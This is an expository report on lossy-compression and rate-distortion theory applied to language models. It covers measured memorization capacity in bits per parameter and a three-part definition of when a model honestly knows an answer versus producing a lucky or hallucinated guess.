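# What lossy-compression theory says about when a trained model can honestly know an answer

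## What does it mean for a model to compress its training data, and to know an answer?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions fit the training text well. The finished model keeps only the weights, which take up much less space than the text. In *i am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin (2026) puts the raw text at tens of terabytes and the finished model at gigabytes. Lossy compression stores data in too little space for an exact copy to be recovered. JPEG compression is lossy, unlike zip compression, which is lossless because it restores every byte. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, sets limits on what lossy compression can preserve. Those limits bear on whether a chatbot's answer, when it comes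 from the weights alone, was stored there or is only a plausible reconstruction.

The damage from lossy compression can be hard to see. In July 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel found that a Xerox office scanner was changing the numbers on a construction plan. His report, *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* (2013), describes a copy that labelled one room as about 22 square metres and the plainly much larger room next to it as 14. In a cost table, a 65 had become an 85, which was noticed only because such tables are usually in ascending order. To save space, the machines cut each page into small image patches, grouped the patches that looked alike, and used one patch from each group in place of all the others. If a small 6 was grouped with 8s, it came out as a crisp 8.

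The lossless version of the same method also stores a small difference image for each reuse, so that the original can be restored. Kriesel concludes that Xerox seems to have left that step out. The bug was eight years old and present in hundreds of thousands of machines. One scanner made the same mistakes every time, while another produced different wrong numbers on each run.

In a February 2023 *New Yorker* essay, "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web", the writer Ted Chiang used the scanners to explain how chatbots come to state invented facts. The scanners are a better analogy than the JPEG in the title, because readers can see that a blurry image has lost detail but can't see that a sharp digit is wrong. Still, a scanner matches shapes and a language model predicts words, so the comparison needs a more exact basis.

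### The training loss is a length in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A stranger's birthday could be any of 365 days (ignoring leap years), so naming the right one takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. If a predictor gave probability *p* to what happened, the *surprisal* is −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for one quarter and 0 for a certainty. *Entropy* is the average surprisal for a predictor that knows the true probabilities.

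Suppose that in some body of text, "the shop closes at" continues with "five" half the time, and with "six" and "seven" a quarter of the time each. The entropy of the next word is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. A code that assigns 0 to "five", 10 to "six" and 11 to "seven" uses exactly 1.5 bits per word on average.

Now suppose a model wrongly gives "seven" a probability of one half and the other two words a quarter each. A code based on its predictions uses two bits for the most common word, and the average rises to 1.75 bits. This average is the *cross-entropy*, the model's surprisal at each word, weighted by how often that word occurs in the real text. The extra 0.25 bits, which come from coding with the wrong probabilities, are the *KL divergence*.

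Cross-entropy is also the loss that training minimizes. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) gives the compressed length of a text as the sum of the surprisals of its tokens, and the training loss is that sum divided by the number of tokens. Developers often report the loss in nats, which use natural logarithms. Dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits, so a loss of 2 nats per token is about 2.9 bits. Minimizing this loss therefore trains a compressor, whether or not the developers set out to build one. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), written by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the process at the core of modern AI as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor.

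A procedure called arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor, so the link between prediction and compression is more than an analogy. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the piece for the actual first symbol, divides that piece in the same way for the second symbol, and continues to the end of the text. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the text "AIXI". The letter A narrows the interval to 0–0.45, the following I narrows it to 0.09–0.36, and after the last letter seven binary digits are enough to identify a point in the final interval. The width of that interval equals the probability that the model gave the whole text. Identifying a point inside an interval of width *w* takes about −log₂ *w* bits, so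 likely texts get short codes.

### A model with its corrections is lossless, and the weights alone are not

Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, made the same point with a person in place of the machine. A volunteer guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, and Shannon wrote a dash for each right guess and the true letter for each wrong one. The volunteer guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly, so the record was mostly dashes. The whole passage could still be recovered from it by an identical twin ("mathematically, not just biologically identical"), who would make the same guesses at the same places and so could fill in every dash. From such experiments Shannon estimated that ordinary English carries about one bit per letter, against 4.7 bits if all 26 letters were equally likely.

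Two copies of the same language model compute the same predictions, so one can compress a text and the other can decompress it. Their setups must match completely. *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (2026) lists what must be the same on both sides: the model, the tokenizer that splits up the text, the handling of context, and the coder's settings.

Delétang and colleagues measured how short the corrections get, using the first billion bytes of a 2006 English Wikipedia dump. The standard program gzip compressed the text to 32.3% of its original size, and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, compressed it to 8.3%. The Chinchilla figure excludes the model itself. Including the weights, at two bytes each, raises it to 14,008%, though Chinchilla was trained on far more text than this one gigabyte.

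The 8.3% is about 83 megabytes of corrections, which were necessary even though Chinchilla's training mix included Wikipedia. Without the corrections, the model is like the scanner without its difference images, because it can still write fluent encyclopedia prose but cannot be relied on to reproduce that Wikipedia text.

The corrections are also unevenly spread. Shannon noticed that wrong guesses clustered at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in the most ways. The birth date in a biography is another such point, because grammar and genre make it nearly certain that a date comes next but give almost no information about which one.

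*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves that a good compressor can be turned into a good predictor if it is *monotone*, meaning that sorting the codes puts the texts in alphabetical order. People had long assumed something similar, but predictors built from compressors such as gzip turned out rather poor. Call a predictor δ-optimal if its cross-entropy is at most δ bits above the entropy of the source, and a compressor δ-optimal if its average code length is at most δ bits above that entropy. Any δ-optimal monotone compressor then gives a δ-optimal predictor. In the other direction, any efficient δ-optimal predictor gives an efficient (δ + 2)-optimal compressor, where the 2 bits are the overhead of arithmetic coding on a complete text.

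When a compressor is monotone, meaning that its codes preserve the order of the texts, texts with the same opening words occupy one unbroken stretch of codes. The share of that stretch belonging to each possible next word gives a prediction. Without monotonicity, the guarantee fails if one-way functions exist, as most cryptography assumes. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Mazor and colleagues showed that, if they exist, some efficient compressor can shrink certain texts to their entropy, while every efficient predictor loses a number of bits proportional to the text's length.

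Data can determine an answer that is still impractical to compute. Suppose a file lists a scrambled password and then the password itself. A compressor that sees the whole file can store the password and recompute the scrambled version from it. A predictor that reads from left to right meets the scrambled version first, and although this determines the password, no fast program can recover it. This is one reason not to assume that a model knows an answer just because the data contains enough information to determine it.

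### How much does training leave in the weights?

We can also use code lengths to estimate what a model has learned. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who start with the same untrained model. Both have the questions, but only Alice has the answers. Alice sends Bob the first answer in a code based on the model's current predictions. Both then train their copies of the model on that answer, Alice uses the updated model to encode the second, and so on. At the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, and the total number of bits sent is the sum of the model's losses on each answer before training on it.

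Some of those bits contributed to lasting improvement in the model, and others encoded detail that no model could have predicted. To separate them, Donoway and colleagues subtract the bits that the finished model would still need for the same number of *new* examples. On a chart of the loss during training, the difference is roughly the area between the curve and its final level. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same area as a crude estimate of a model's information content.

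The measure gives the odd result of zero for memorized random birthdays. Sending the random birthdays of 1,000 invented people takes about 8.5 bits each, or about 8,500 bits in total. Suppose a model trains until it recites them all perfectly. It still needs 8.5 bits for each of 1,000 new people, so the subtraction leaves zero, which matches the paper's finding that random labels give a value near zero. Yet the weights must hold about 8,500 bits about the first 1,000 people, because otherwise the model could not recite their birthdays.

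Both numbers are right. The zero measures what carries over to new cases, and the 8,500 measures unstructured facts, which nothing else implies and a model has to store one by one. The first measure can even fall below zero. If the trained model confidently assigns wrong dates to strangers and leaves the true date a probability of 1 in 5,000, encoding each stranger's date takes 12.3 bits, nearly 4 bits more than giving every day equal probability.

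The standard measure for the stored kind is *mutual information*, the average number of bits that knowing one thing saves in describing another. Suppose a fact has eight equally likely answers, so specifying the right one takes 3 bits, and the weights preserve only which half of the list contains it. The mutual information between the weights and the fact is then 1 bit. Four candidates remain, so the best possible guess is right a quarter of the time.

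By the *data-processing inequality*, no processing of the weights can raise that 1 bit unless new information about the fact comes from outside. *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (2017) applies the inequality to the layers of a network, none of which can contain more information than the input did. The inequality also applies to cleverer prompts and longer chains of reasoning, which may help a model use its 1 bit but cannot supply the other 2 bits unless the question itself contains information about the fact.

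The size of a network's weight file is a poor measure of how much information the weights hold, because many weights can change slightly or greatly without affecting the output. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) therefore measures this information by how precisely one must specify the weights to keep the loss at a given level. The paper also distinguishes the weights, which represent past training data, from the *activations*, the temporary values that a network computes from each new input.

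### Two things that go by the name of compression

That distinction clears up a confusion in the current literature. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) argue that training a language model is lossy compression, and they measure the model's activations. They build on the information bottleneck, a theory in which a good internal representation keeps whatever helps predict the output and drops everything else about the input. For each model, they estimate how much information the activations carry about the preceding text (complexity) and about the text that follows (expressivity). By the data-processing inequality, expressivity cannot exceed complexity, and the ratio of the two shows how close a model comes to that limit.

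Estimating these numbers for a large model takes several approximations. Conklin and colleagues place each activation vector on a sphere, measure its closeness to a set of random reference points, and compute entropy from the average pattern. They shorten the context to one token or a few because most long contexts occur only once. For text, they use a sample of 10,000 passages from a web crawl.

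In OLMo2 7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, expressivity rose first. Complexity then fell over a long phase as the model moved closer to the limit. The 32-billion-weight version followed the same pattern, but the 1-billion-weight version did not go through the second phase. Across 47 open models, the ratio correlated with benchmark performance at 0.52, while expressivity alone correlated at only 0.08.

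Earlier studies of small networks found that the compression phase can depend on the type of nonlinearity, and that networks can generalize without a compression phase. The new results make the pattern look more general than those studies suggested, but a correlation across 47 models does not establish that compression causes the better scores. The paper also acknowledges that the limit is simple and looser than the true bottleneck frontier.

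If someone asks a model for Ada Lovelace's birthday and makes a typing error, representational compression governs whether the activations still register the error. It does not measure how many facts the model has stored. Whether the model answers "10 December" depends on what training stored in the weights, and on how much room was left after everything else. Honest knowledge depends on this second kind of compression, storage in limited memory. The theory of lossy storage describes it as a trade-off between *rate*, the bits of memory used per fact, and *distortion*, here usually the share of wrong answers.

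### When does a model honestly know something?

A right answer is not enough, since guesses are sometimes right. A workable definition of honest knowledge asks for three things:

- **Storage:** the weights hold information that singles out the answer.
- **Retrieval:** the question, asked in an ordinary way, brings that answer out.
- **Separation:** the model's confidence sets the answer apart from a guess.

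The Lovelace birthday can meet all three. Suppose the model gives 10 December a probability of 0.95. Encoding the true date then takes 0.07 bits instead of 8.5, so the weights have supplied nearly all the information needed to identify it. If the same model puts no date above 0.02 for people it has no record of, its confidence also differs between the birthdays it has stored and those it hasn't.

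If we ask the model about 10,000 of those unrecorded people and require a date each time, about 27 answers will be right by luck. There is no storage behind those 27, and if the model states all 10,000 answers in the same assured tone, there is no separation either. The 9,973 wrong answers are hallucinations, meaning plausible but false answers given as fact. The 27 right answers were produced in the same way.

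Philosophers have long argued over such cases. Bertrand Russell described a person who reads the time from a stopped clock just when it happens to be right. Edmund Gettier's short 1963 paper convinced most epistemologists that a true belief held for good reasons can still fall short of knowledge if it is true by accident. Ernest Sosa and Duncan Pritchard later developed different versions of the proposal that a known belief must be *safe*, meaning that it could not easily have been false.

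The 27 birthdays fail that test badly. Kriesel reached a similar verdict on the scanners from a legal perspective. He argues that once a machine is known to have used lossy patch matching, the reused patches prove nothing about the original page, whether or not a particular scan contains an error. A correct 8 that came from the wrong patch is correct only by luck, like the right time read from Russell's stopped clock.

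It is less obvious whether a model knows an answer that it has to work out. For example, perhaps no training document discussed whether Bach and Mozart could have met. But if the weights store that Bach died in 1750 and that Mozart was born in 1756, they contain enough information to determine that the answer is no, and a model that works through the dates retrieves that information. This counts as knowledge and is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the conclusion contains no information about the world that wasn't in the stored dates. Birthdays and phone numbers are a harder test because the model can't derive them from other facts. The scrambled password also shows that some conclusions follow from stored facts but can't be reached with any practical amount of reasoning.

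The last case is a fact that the model holds but is unsure of. Say the correct birthday gets a probability of 0.3 and every other day gets far less. Encoding the true date now takes 1.7 bits instead of 8.5, so the weights hold most of the information needed, and the right date is the model's first choice. Whether this is honest knowledge depends on the probabilities the model gives to dates it invents. If its first choice for an unrecorded person never gets above 0.02, then 0.3 is a clear signal, even if the answer needs a hedge. If invented dates also get 0.3, the probability no longer distinguishes them from the fact. The model must then either assert the fact along with the inventions or *abstain*, meaning say "I don't know", and lose the fact with them. Separation is therefore a property of a model over many questions, and it can't be seen in a single answer.

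"Honest" has a stricter meaning here than in some of the literature on language models. *Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) distinguishes a truthful system, which avoids stating falsehoods, from an honest one, which states only what it believes. By that definition, a model with a firm false "belief" about a birthday would be honest in asserting it, and so would a model that made a lucky guess and said it was guessing. Neither case is honest knowledge in the sense above, because the false belief is wrong and the guess isn't based on stored information. The three conditions can be applied without settling whether a model believes anything, because they require only a probability for each answer and a record of how often answers at that probability turn out to be right.

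## How many bits of fact can a model hold?

Storage, the first condition for honest knowledge, depends on how much information a model's weights, or parameters, can hold. To measure this capacity, researchers generate random facts, so that they know exactly how many bits each fact contains and no model can guess it. They train a model on the facts, calculate how many bits its predictions save in encoding them, and divide by the number of parameters.

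Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented profiles of up to 20 million people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun. Specifying one of the 67,200 possible birth dates takes 16 bits, one of 200 cities takes 7.6, and a whole profile takes 47.6. They used sentence templates to turn the profiles into short biographies, and trained models based on GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI design, only on those biographies.

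The estimate uses only the loss on the words that state a fact, because predicting "was born on" takes no knowledge of the person. Names also count as facts. They came from a pool of 160 million, so recording which 10 million appear in the data takes about log₂(160/10) = 4 bits per name. Including the names, perfect knowledge of 10 million people comes to about 516 million bits.

An exposure is one appearance of a fact in training, in any wording. After 1,000 exposures per fact, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter at their peak, and none stored more than 2.3. Deep models stored about as much as wide ones. Models learned nearly all of their data when it required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, so about 290 million parameters would be enough for the data on the 10 million people. After only 100 exposures per fact, the peak fell to about 1 bit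 per parameter.

### Random data leaves nothing to generalize

Stored bits are harder to count for ordinary text, because a model can compress a sentence from its training data either because it stored that sentence or because it learned English. *How much can language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2026) separates *unintended memorization*, the information a model contains about a specific dataset, from *generalization*, the information it contains about the process that generates such data.

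Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, who reuse the method, put it into a formula. Take a reference predictor that knows the general process but has no information about the particular text *x*. If the reference gives the text probability Q(*x*), and the trained model encodes it in ℓ(*x*) bits, the memorized bits are

m(*x*) = max(0, −log₂ Q(*x*) − ℓ(*x*)).

If the reference model needs 40 bits to encode a sentence and the trained model needs 15, the trained model has memorized 25 bits of it. If both need 15, the trained model has memorized nothing, however well it predicts the sentence.

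Nobody knows the true Q for English, but for random data it is known exactly. Tan and colleagues use sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 equally likely ones. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704. No sequence helps to predict another, so any bits the model saves below 704 must have been stored in its weights during training. As the number of sequences grows, the total saved rises and then levels off, and its highest value is the model's capacity. Using this method, Morris and colleagues found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models, in a study of hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters.

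They also varied the size of the dataset and found that models memorize until their capacity fills. After that, unintended memorization falls as the models begin to generalize, probably because a model without room for every text can still lower its loss by storing patterns that many texts share.

However, a model can generalize before its memory is full. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers (the type of network behind nearly all language models) on division in clock arithmetic. Some of these models learned the general rule without first memorizing the examples, even though their estimated capacity was well above the size of the dataset. Song and Ye attribute this to speed, since a small model with room for all the answers may still find the rule sooner than it could memorize them.

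### Why the measurements disagree

Song and Ye also measured capacity and got less than a quarter of the 3.6 bits. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) measures it using bare three-part facts such as "Paris, capital of, France", with the answers assigned at random. Tan and colleagues compare ordinary training with LoRA adapters, small sets of trainable weights added to a finished model whose own weights stay fixed.

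| Study | What the models memorized | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2.0–2.3 at the peak |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 100 exposures | About 1 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Three-part facts, up to 40,000 exposures | 2.04–2.19 on larger sets |
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | About 3.6 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random sequences, all weights trainable | 3.95 |
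| Tan and colleagues | Random sequences, LoRA adapters | 2.0–3.4 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 |

Training time accounts for some of the spread. Tan and colleagues measured their small-model runs at several points between 16,000 and 256,000 steps, and the early measurements were 14% to 34% below the final ones. But more training does not seem to raise factual storage far above 2 bits, since Basareh and colleagues allowed 40 times as many exposures as Allen-Zhu and Li and got almost the same figure.

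The gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter may come partly from how the two methods define capacity. Basareh and colleagues look for the smallest model that gets every fact right, while the random-sequence method takes the largest total stored, even if the model has stored many sequences only in part. For example, an adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, stored 98% of the bits in 800 random sequences, or 1.0 bit per parameter. With 3,200 sequences, it stored 2.2 bits per parameter but only 54% of the data.

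Song and Ye's low figure comes from very small models, with roughly 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, trained on examples that each had one random label worth 6.8 bits. They used strong weight decay, which shrinks the weights, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Tan and colleagues used neither on their adapters. Song and Ye's score also loses points when a model is confidently wrong, whereas m(*x*) never goes below zero. Any of these differences could lower their figure. Song and Ye present their maxima as storage achieved in their tests, not as an upper limit for the architecture.

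A low capacity measurement can even come from a limit outside the parameters being trained to store facts. Tan and colleagues attached an adapter to a frozen network with random weights, and it stored only 0.71 bits per parameter because the network's output scale was too small to give any token a probability above about 2%. When they added one trainable number to rescale the output, the same adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter. Capacity also varied with the adapter's location. Adapters of nearly equal size stored 3.06 bits per parameter in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, and 2.03 in the attention layers, which combine information across positions.

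#### Numerical precision and what counts as a parameter

A parameter stored as an 8-bit number can't hold more than 8 bits, but capacity doesn't rise in proportion to precision. For training in 32-bit numbers, Tan and colleagues quote a figure of 3.83 bits per parameter from Morris and colleagues, barely above the headline 3.6. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded trained 16-bit models to 8 bits with almost no loss of facts. Rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter, though they suggest that a model might do better with the rounding applied during training.

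In theory, a transformer can store far more per parameter if its parameters are precise enough. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, proved that a transformer can memorize N labels with roughly √N parameters if the inputs are well separated. A million random yes-or-no labels contain a million bits, so a network with 1,000 parameters would need about 1,000 bits in each, while ordinary hardware uses 8 to 32. The theorem allows parameters this precise, so Kajitsuka and Sato count the bits per parameter as well as the number of parameters.

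Basareh and colleagues report that the number of facts a transformer can memorize grows exponentially with its width, the length of the vectors it computes with. This is consistent with the 2-bit figure if the parameter count includes the embedding table, which stores one vector for each token. Their largest set has 49,920 facts at about 14 bits each, or 700,000 bits, and the smallest network that learned it has 4,617 parameters outside the table. Those parameters would have to hold 152 bits each, but they are 32-bit numbers, so the table must store the rest. Every entity in these experiments has its own token, so the table grows with the number of facts and ends up with 99% of all parameters. Including it brings the result to about 2.2 bits per parameter.

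### How many birthdays fit into a billion parameters?

A date of birth within the last 80 years is one of about 29,220 days, so it takes 14.8 bits to store. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters holds 2 billion bits, enough for about 135 million dates of birth if it stores nothing else and the names take no space. At 1 bit per parameter, the figure after 100 exposures, it holds about 67 million.

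But storing names does take bits. If the 135 million people come from a world population of 8 billion, Allen-Zhu and Li's formula adds log₂(8,000/135), or about 6 bits per person, and the number of people the model can store falls below 100 million. A model could in principle do without these bits, because the question already supplies the name, but it would then return a date for every name, including those of people it hasn't stored. Telling the two groups apart takes additional bits, so separation, the third condition for honest knowledge, uses memory too.

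Real facts can also take fewer bits to store than random ones. If the rest of a biography narrows a birth to a 15-year range, the date takes 12.4 bits instead of 14.8. This makes it hard to say how many bits the world's facts contain. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. The estimate assumes that those 20.5 billion words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or under 0.7 bits per word. Lu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters to memorize Wikidata, a large public database of facts. Basareh and colleagues object that the models behind that estimate were trained for only 50 to 200 passes through the data, though accuracy kept improving up to 1,000. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) instead estimates a model's size from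 the facts it can recall.

### Facts share the memory with language and skills

The other condition, that the model stores nothing else, fails by a much wider margin. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, define the *memory budget* for a set of facts K as I(W; K), the mutual information between the weights W and those facts. They argue that it is orders of magnitude smaller than the parameter count. Let Θ stand for everything with a pattern, such as grammar and arithmetic. If the facts are independent of the patterns, then

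I(W; K) + I(W; Θ) ≤ I(W; K, Θ).

The right-hand side is the information the weights hold about patterns and facts together, so the more bits go to patterns, the fewer are left for facts. If a billion-parameter model used 90% of its 2 billion bits for language and skills, it would have room for 13.5 million birthdays, even if storing the names took no bits. The 90% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real split.

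Training favours whatever lowers the loss most. Suppose a rule of grammar takes 1,000 bits to store and saves a thousandth of a bit per token over a trillion tokens. The rule saves a billion bits in total, or a million for each bit of memory. A birthday that appears ten times in the same text saves at most 10 bits for each bit of memory. Guo and Li expect structured knowledge to take precedence for this reason.

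Language may also take a lot of capacity to store. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) analyses a simple linear predictor that represents contexts as random vectors. In this model, a context with *k* possible next words takes about *k* times as much capacity as a context with only one. Remembering that 20 words could follow a phrase therefore takes about as much capacity as remembering 20 facts with one-word answers. Large networks can use less capacity by sharing patterns between contexts, so the factor of *k* may not apply to them.

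Junk in the training data can also reduce how many useful facts a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful biographies with seven parts junk biographies, which described 100 million other invented people. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of up to 20. The junk slowed the learning of the useful facts rather than filling the memory, since each junk person appeared less than once on average and the models learned almost nothing about them. With junk and 1,000 exposures to each useful fact, capacity was only 1.3 times lower than after 100 exposures without junk. Adding a special token at the start of every useful biography, comparable to a trusted site's name at the top of a page, cut the 20-fold loss to twofold. Junk about only 1,000 people, repeated many times, did no harm.

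Training may leave much of a model's capacity unused. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 addition problems. At 2 bits per parameter, it had room for over 4 million bits, but it stored only about 193 bits specific to those problems. In another task, they planted random two-digit codes among the training answers. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains directly on the correct answers, stored 92% of the codes' bits. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct attempts, stored none, because the model hardly ever produced a code by chance and so was almost never rewarded for one.

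### Why accuracy can require memorizing rare examples

Guo and Li's other reason for a small budget is regularization, which covers techniques such as weight decay that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely. Several theories of learning link good performance on new data to limited memorization. A model that memorizes noise will do worse on new cases.

Vitaly Feldman's *Does learning require memorization?* (2020) makes the case for memorization. Many kinds of data have a long tail of rare types. For example, a photo collection might include thousands of bird species that appear only once each. A learner can't tell whether a lone photo is a mistake or its only example of a rare species. If a fifth of all future photos show species it has seen once, ignoring lone examples could lower its accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. It does better to memorize them all, including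 some that turn out to be useless.

In 2021, Brown and colleagues proved that for certain tasks, any sufficiently accurate learner must keep nearly all the information in many of its training examples, even though most of that information is irrelevant to the task. With only one example of a type, the learner cannot determine which details will matter.

The reason to memorize a birthday is simpler, because no other example can help predict it. Guo and Li draw on this work to argue that regularization, though useful against noise, can hurt a model on rare facts that have no pattern. Each such fact adds so little to the total loss that training puts little pressure on the model to store it, even if rare facts together make up a large share of what people ask. Guo and Li's analysis favours further training on the facts themselves, which tends to increase the share of the model's memory used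 for them.

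## What happens to facts when there is too little memory for all of them?

Suppose a machine has one bit of memory for the answers to three unrelated yes-or-no questions. If it stores the first answer and guesses the other two, it gets two right on average. It does better by storing whichever answer is more common and giving it to all three questions. It then gets all three right in a quarter of cases and two right in the rest, an average of 2.25.

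However, the memory no longer holds any individual answer. Each reply has a 75% chance of being right, and nothing in the machine marks the wrong ones. The wrong replies are *compression errors*, meaning the fact was in the training data but the model stored it too coarsely. Rate-distortion theory, which Shannon developed in a 1959 paper, gives the lowest possible error rate for any amount of memory per fact.

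### How many bits does a given error rate take?

If M unrelated facts each have K equally likely answers, there are K^M possible lists of answers, and storing one exactly takes M log₂ K bits. If we allow a fraction D of the answers to be wrong, one stored list can represent every true list that differs from it in about DM places, so the code needs fewer lists.

To find out how many fewer, we count the true lists that one stored list can cover. There are about 2^(M h(D)) ways to choose the wrong places, where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability D. Each wrong place has K − 1 possible true answers, which contributes a factor of (K − 1)^(DM). Dividing K^M by the product of these two numbers gives the number of lists needed. The logarithm of that number, divided by M, is the number of bits per fact:

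R(D) = log₂ K − h(D) − D log₂(K − 1).

This is the *rate-distortion function*. It applies to error rates up to 1 − 1/K, which random guessing achieves with no memory. *Rate-Accuracy Bounds in Visual Coding for Machines* (2025) uses the same function for compressing images for machine vision. No code can go below the rate this function gives, but codes can approach it by encoding many items together. The three-question trick encodes too few items to get close. With a third of a bit per yes-or-no fact, it gets 25% wrong, while the best code for a long list gets 17% wrong.

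With ten possible answers, storing a fact exactly takes 3.32 bits. At 1.6 bits per fact, less than half as much, the best code still gets 72.5% of the answers right.

### Errors on seen facts and errors on unseen ones

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, apply this function to a model that answers from memory alone. There are N possible questions, and each has one of K answers, drawn at random. Training shows the model M of the questions with their answers. The model keeps B bits, and must then answer questions drawn evenly from all N. Write δ(r) for the lowest error rate possible with r bits per fact, which is the rate-distortion function read in reverse. Wang and colleagues prove that

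error ≥ (M/N) δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N)(1 − 1/K).

The first term is compression error. The second is *coverage error*, which comes from questions whose answers were never in the training data.

Suppose there are 5,000 questions with ten possible answers each, and the model has seen 500 of them and has 160 bits of memory. It then has 0.32 bits per seen fact, which gives a δ of 0.653. Compression contributes 0.065 to the total error and coverage contributes 0.81, so the model gets at least 87.5% of the questions wrong. Most of these errors are on facts the model never saw, but it also gets about two thirds of the seen facts wrong.

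A memory of B bits has at most 2^B states, so it carries at most B bits of information about the seen answers. By the data-processing inequality, the model's replies can't carry more. Replies with an error rate of D must carry at least R(D) bits per fact, so R(D) can't exceed B/M. The error rate on seen facts is therefore at least δ(B/M). For an unseen question, the true answer is independent of everything in memory, so no method has more than a 1/K chance of getting it right. Weighting the two error rates by their shares of the questions gives the bound.

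The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the answers are random, so the model cannot use shortcuts such as guessing a person's native language from their name. Real knowledge has many regularities, so Wang and colleagues offer this as a baseline for unstructured facts. The second is that the model has access to the list of seen questions without storing it in the B bits, which hold only answers. Recording which 500 of 5,000 questions the model has seen would take about 2,340 bits. Counting the list toward B could only make the errors worse, so the bound would still hold.

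Under these assumptions, the bound is also achievable for long lists of facts. With only 500 facts, even the best code would get slightly more than 65.3% of them wrong.

### More facts need not hurt

Wang and colleagues call storage *forced* when all the seen facts must share the memory, and *selective* when the learner can choose how many of them to store. More data can never raise the error of an ideal selective learner, since it can ignore the surplus. Their calculations for 160 bits and 5,000 questions show that forced storage need not suffer either:

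| Seen facts | Bits per seen fact | Wrong on seen facts | Wrong on all questions, forced storage | Wrong on all questions, up to 48 facts stored exactly and the rest guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 | 1.1% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| 100 | 1.6 | 27.5% | 88.8% | 89.1% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 78.7% | 85.5% | 89.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.032 | 83.1% | 83.1% | 89.1% |

When memory is too small for every fact, storing more of them makes each one less reliable but lowers the total error. With 500 seen facts, forced storage gets about 173 right, while storing 48 exactly and guessing the other 452 gets only about 93 right.

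Sharing memory across all the facts leads to fewer errors because the last bits used to store a fact prevent the fewest errors. Storing 50 facts perfectly takes 166 bits, but with 160 bits the error rate is only 1.1%. The remaining 6 bits prevent more errors if they are used for other facts. In this model, a learner that must answer every question and is penalized equally for every error therefore has no reason to be selective about which facts it stores, even if it can be.

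Total error can rise with more data if there is another problem. Wang and colleagues mention interference between facts and tests that concentrate on the facts competing for memory as examples.

### The same 160 bits when the model may abstain

The comparison below is this report's own calculation. It uses the 160 bits, 500 seen facts and ten possible answers from above and leaves out the unseen questions.

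A *lossy code* that minimizes errors gets about 35% of the 500 answers right and 65% wrong. An *exact code* stores 48 answers, which take just under 160 bits, and abstains on the other 452. It gets 9.6% right and none wrong. The list of seen questions doesn't count toward the memory limit, so the exact code can store the answers to the first 48 questions in alphabetical order without using extra memory to record which ones they are.

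*Functional Information, Optimal Channel Simulation and Lossy Source Coding* (Flamich, Hill and colleagues, 2026) gives the rate-distortion function for a penalty of 1 for an abstention and an infinite penalty for a wrong answer. The rate is log₂ K times the share of questions answered. With 0.32 bits per fact and log₂ K = 3.32, a code that never gives a wrong answer can answer at most 0.32/3.32, or 9.6%, of the questions.

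If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c, the lossy code averages 0.347 − 0.653c per question and the exact code averages 0.096. The exact code therefore scores higher when c is greater than about 0.38.

The exact code's 48 answers meet the conditions for honest knowledge, but the lossy code's right answers don't, because the memory holds only 0.32 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify each one. Each of the lossy code's 500 replies is also as likely to be wrong as any other, so confidence can't distinguish the right ones from the wrong ones. Whether the better of the two codes is an honest one therefore depends on how answers are scored.

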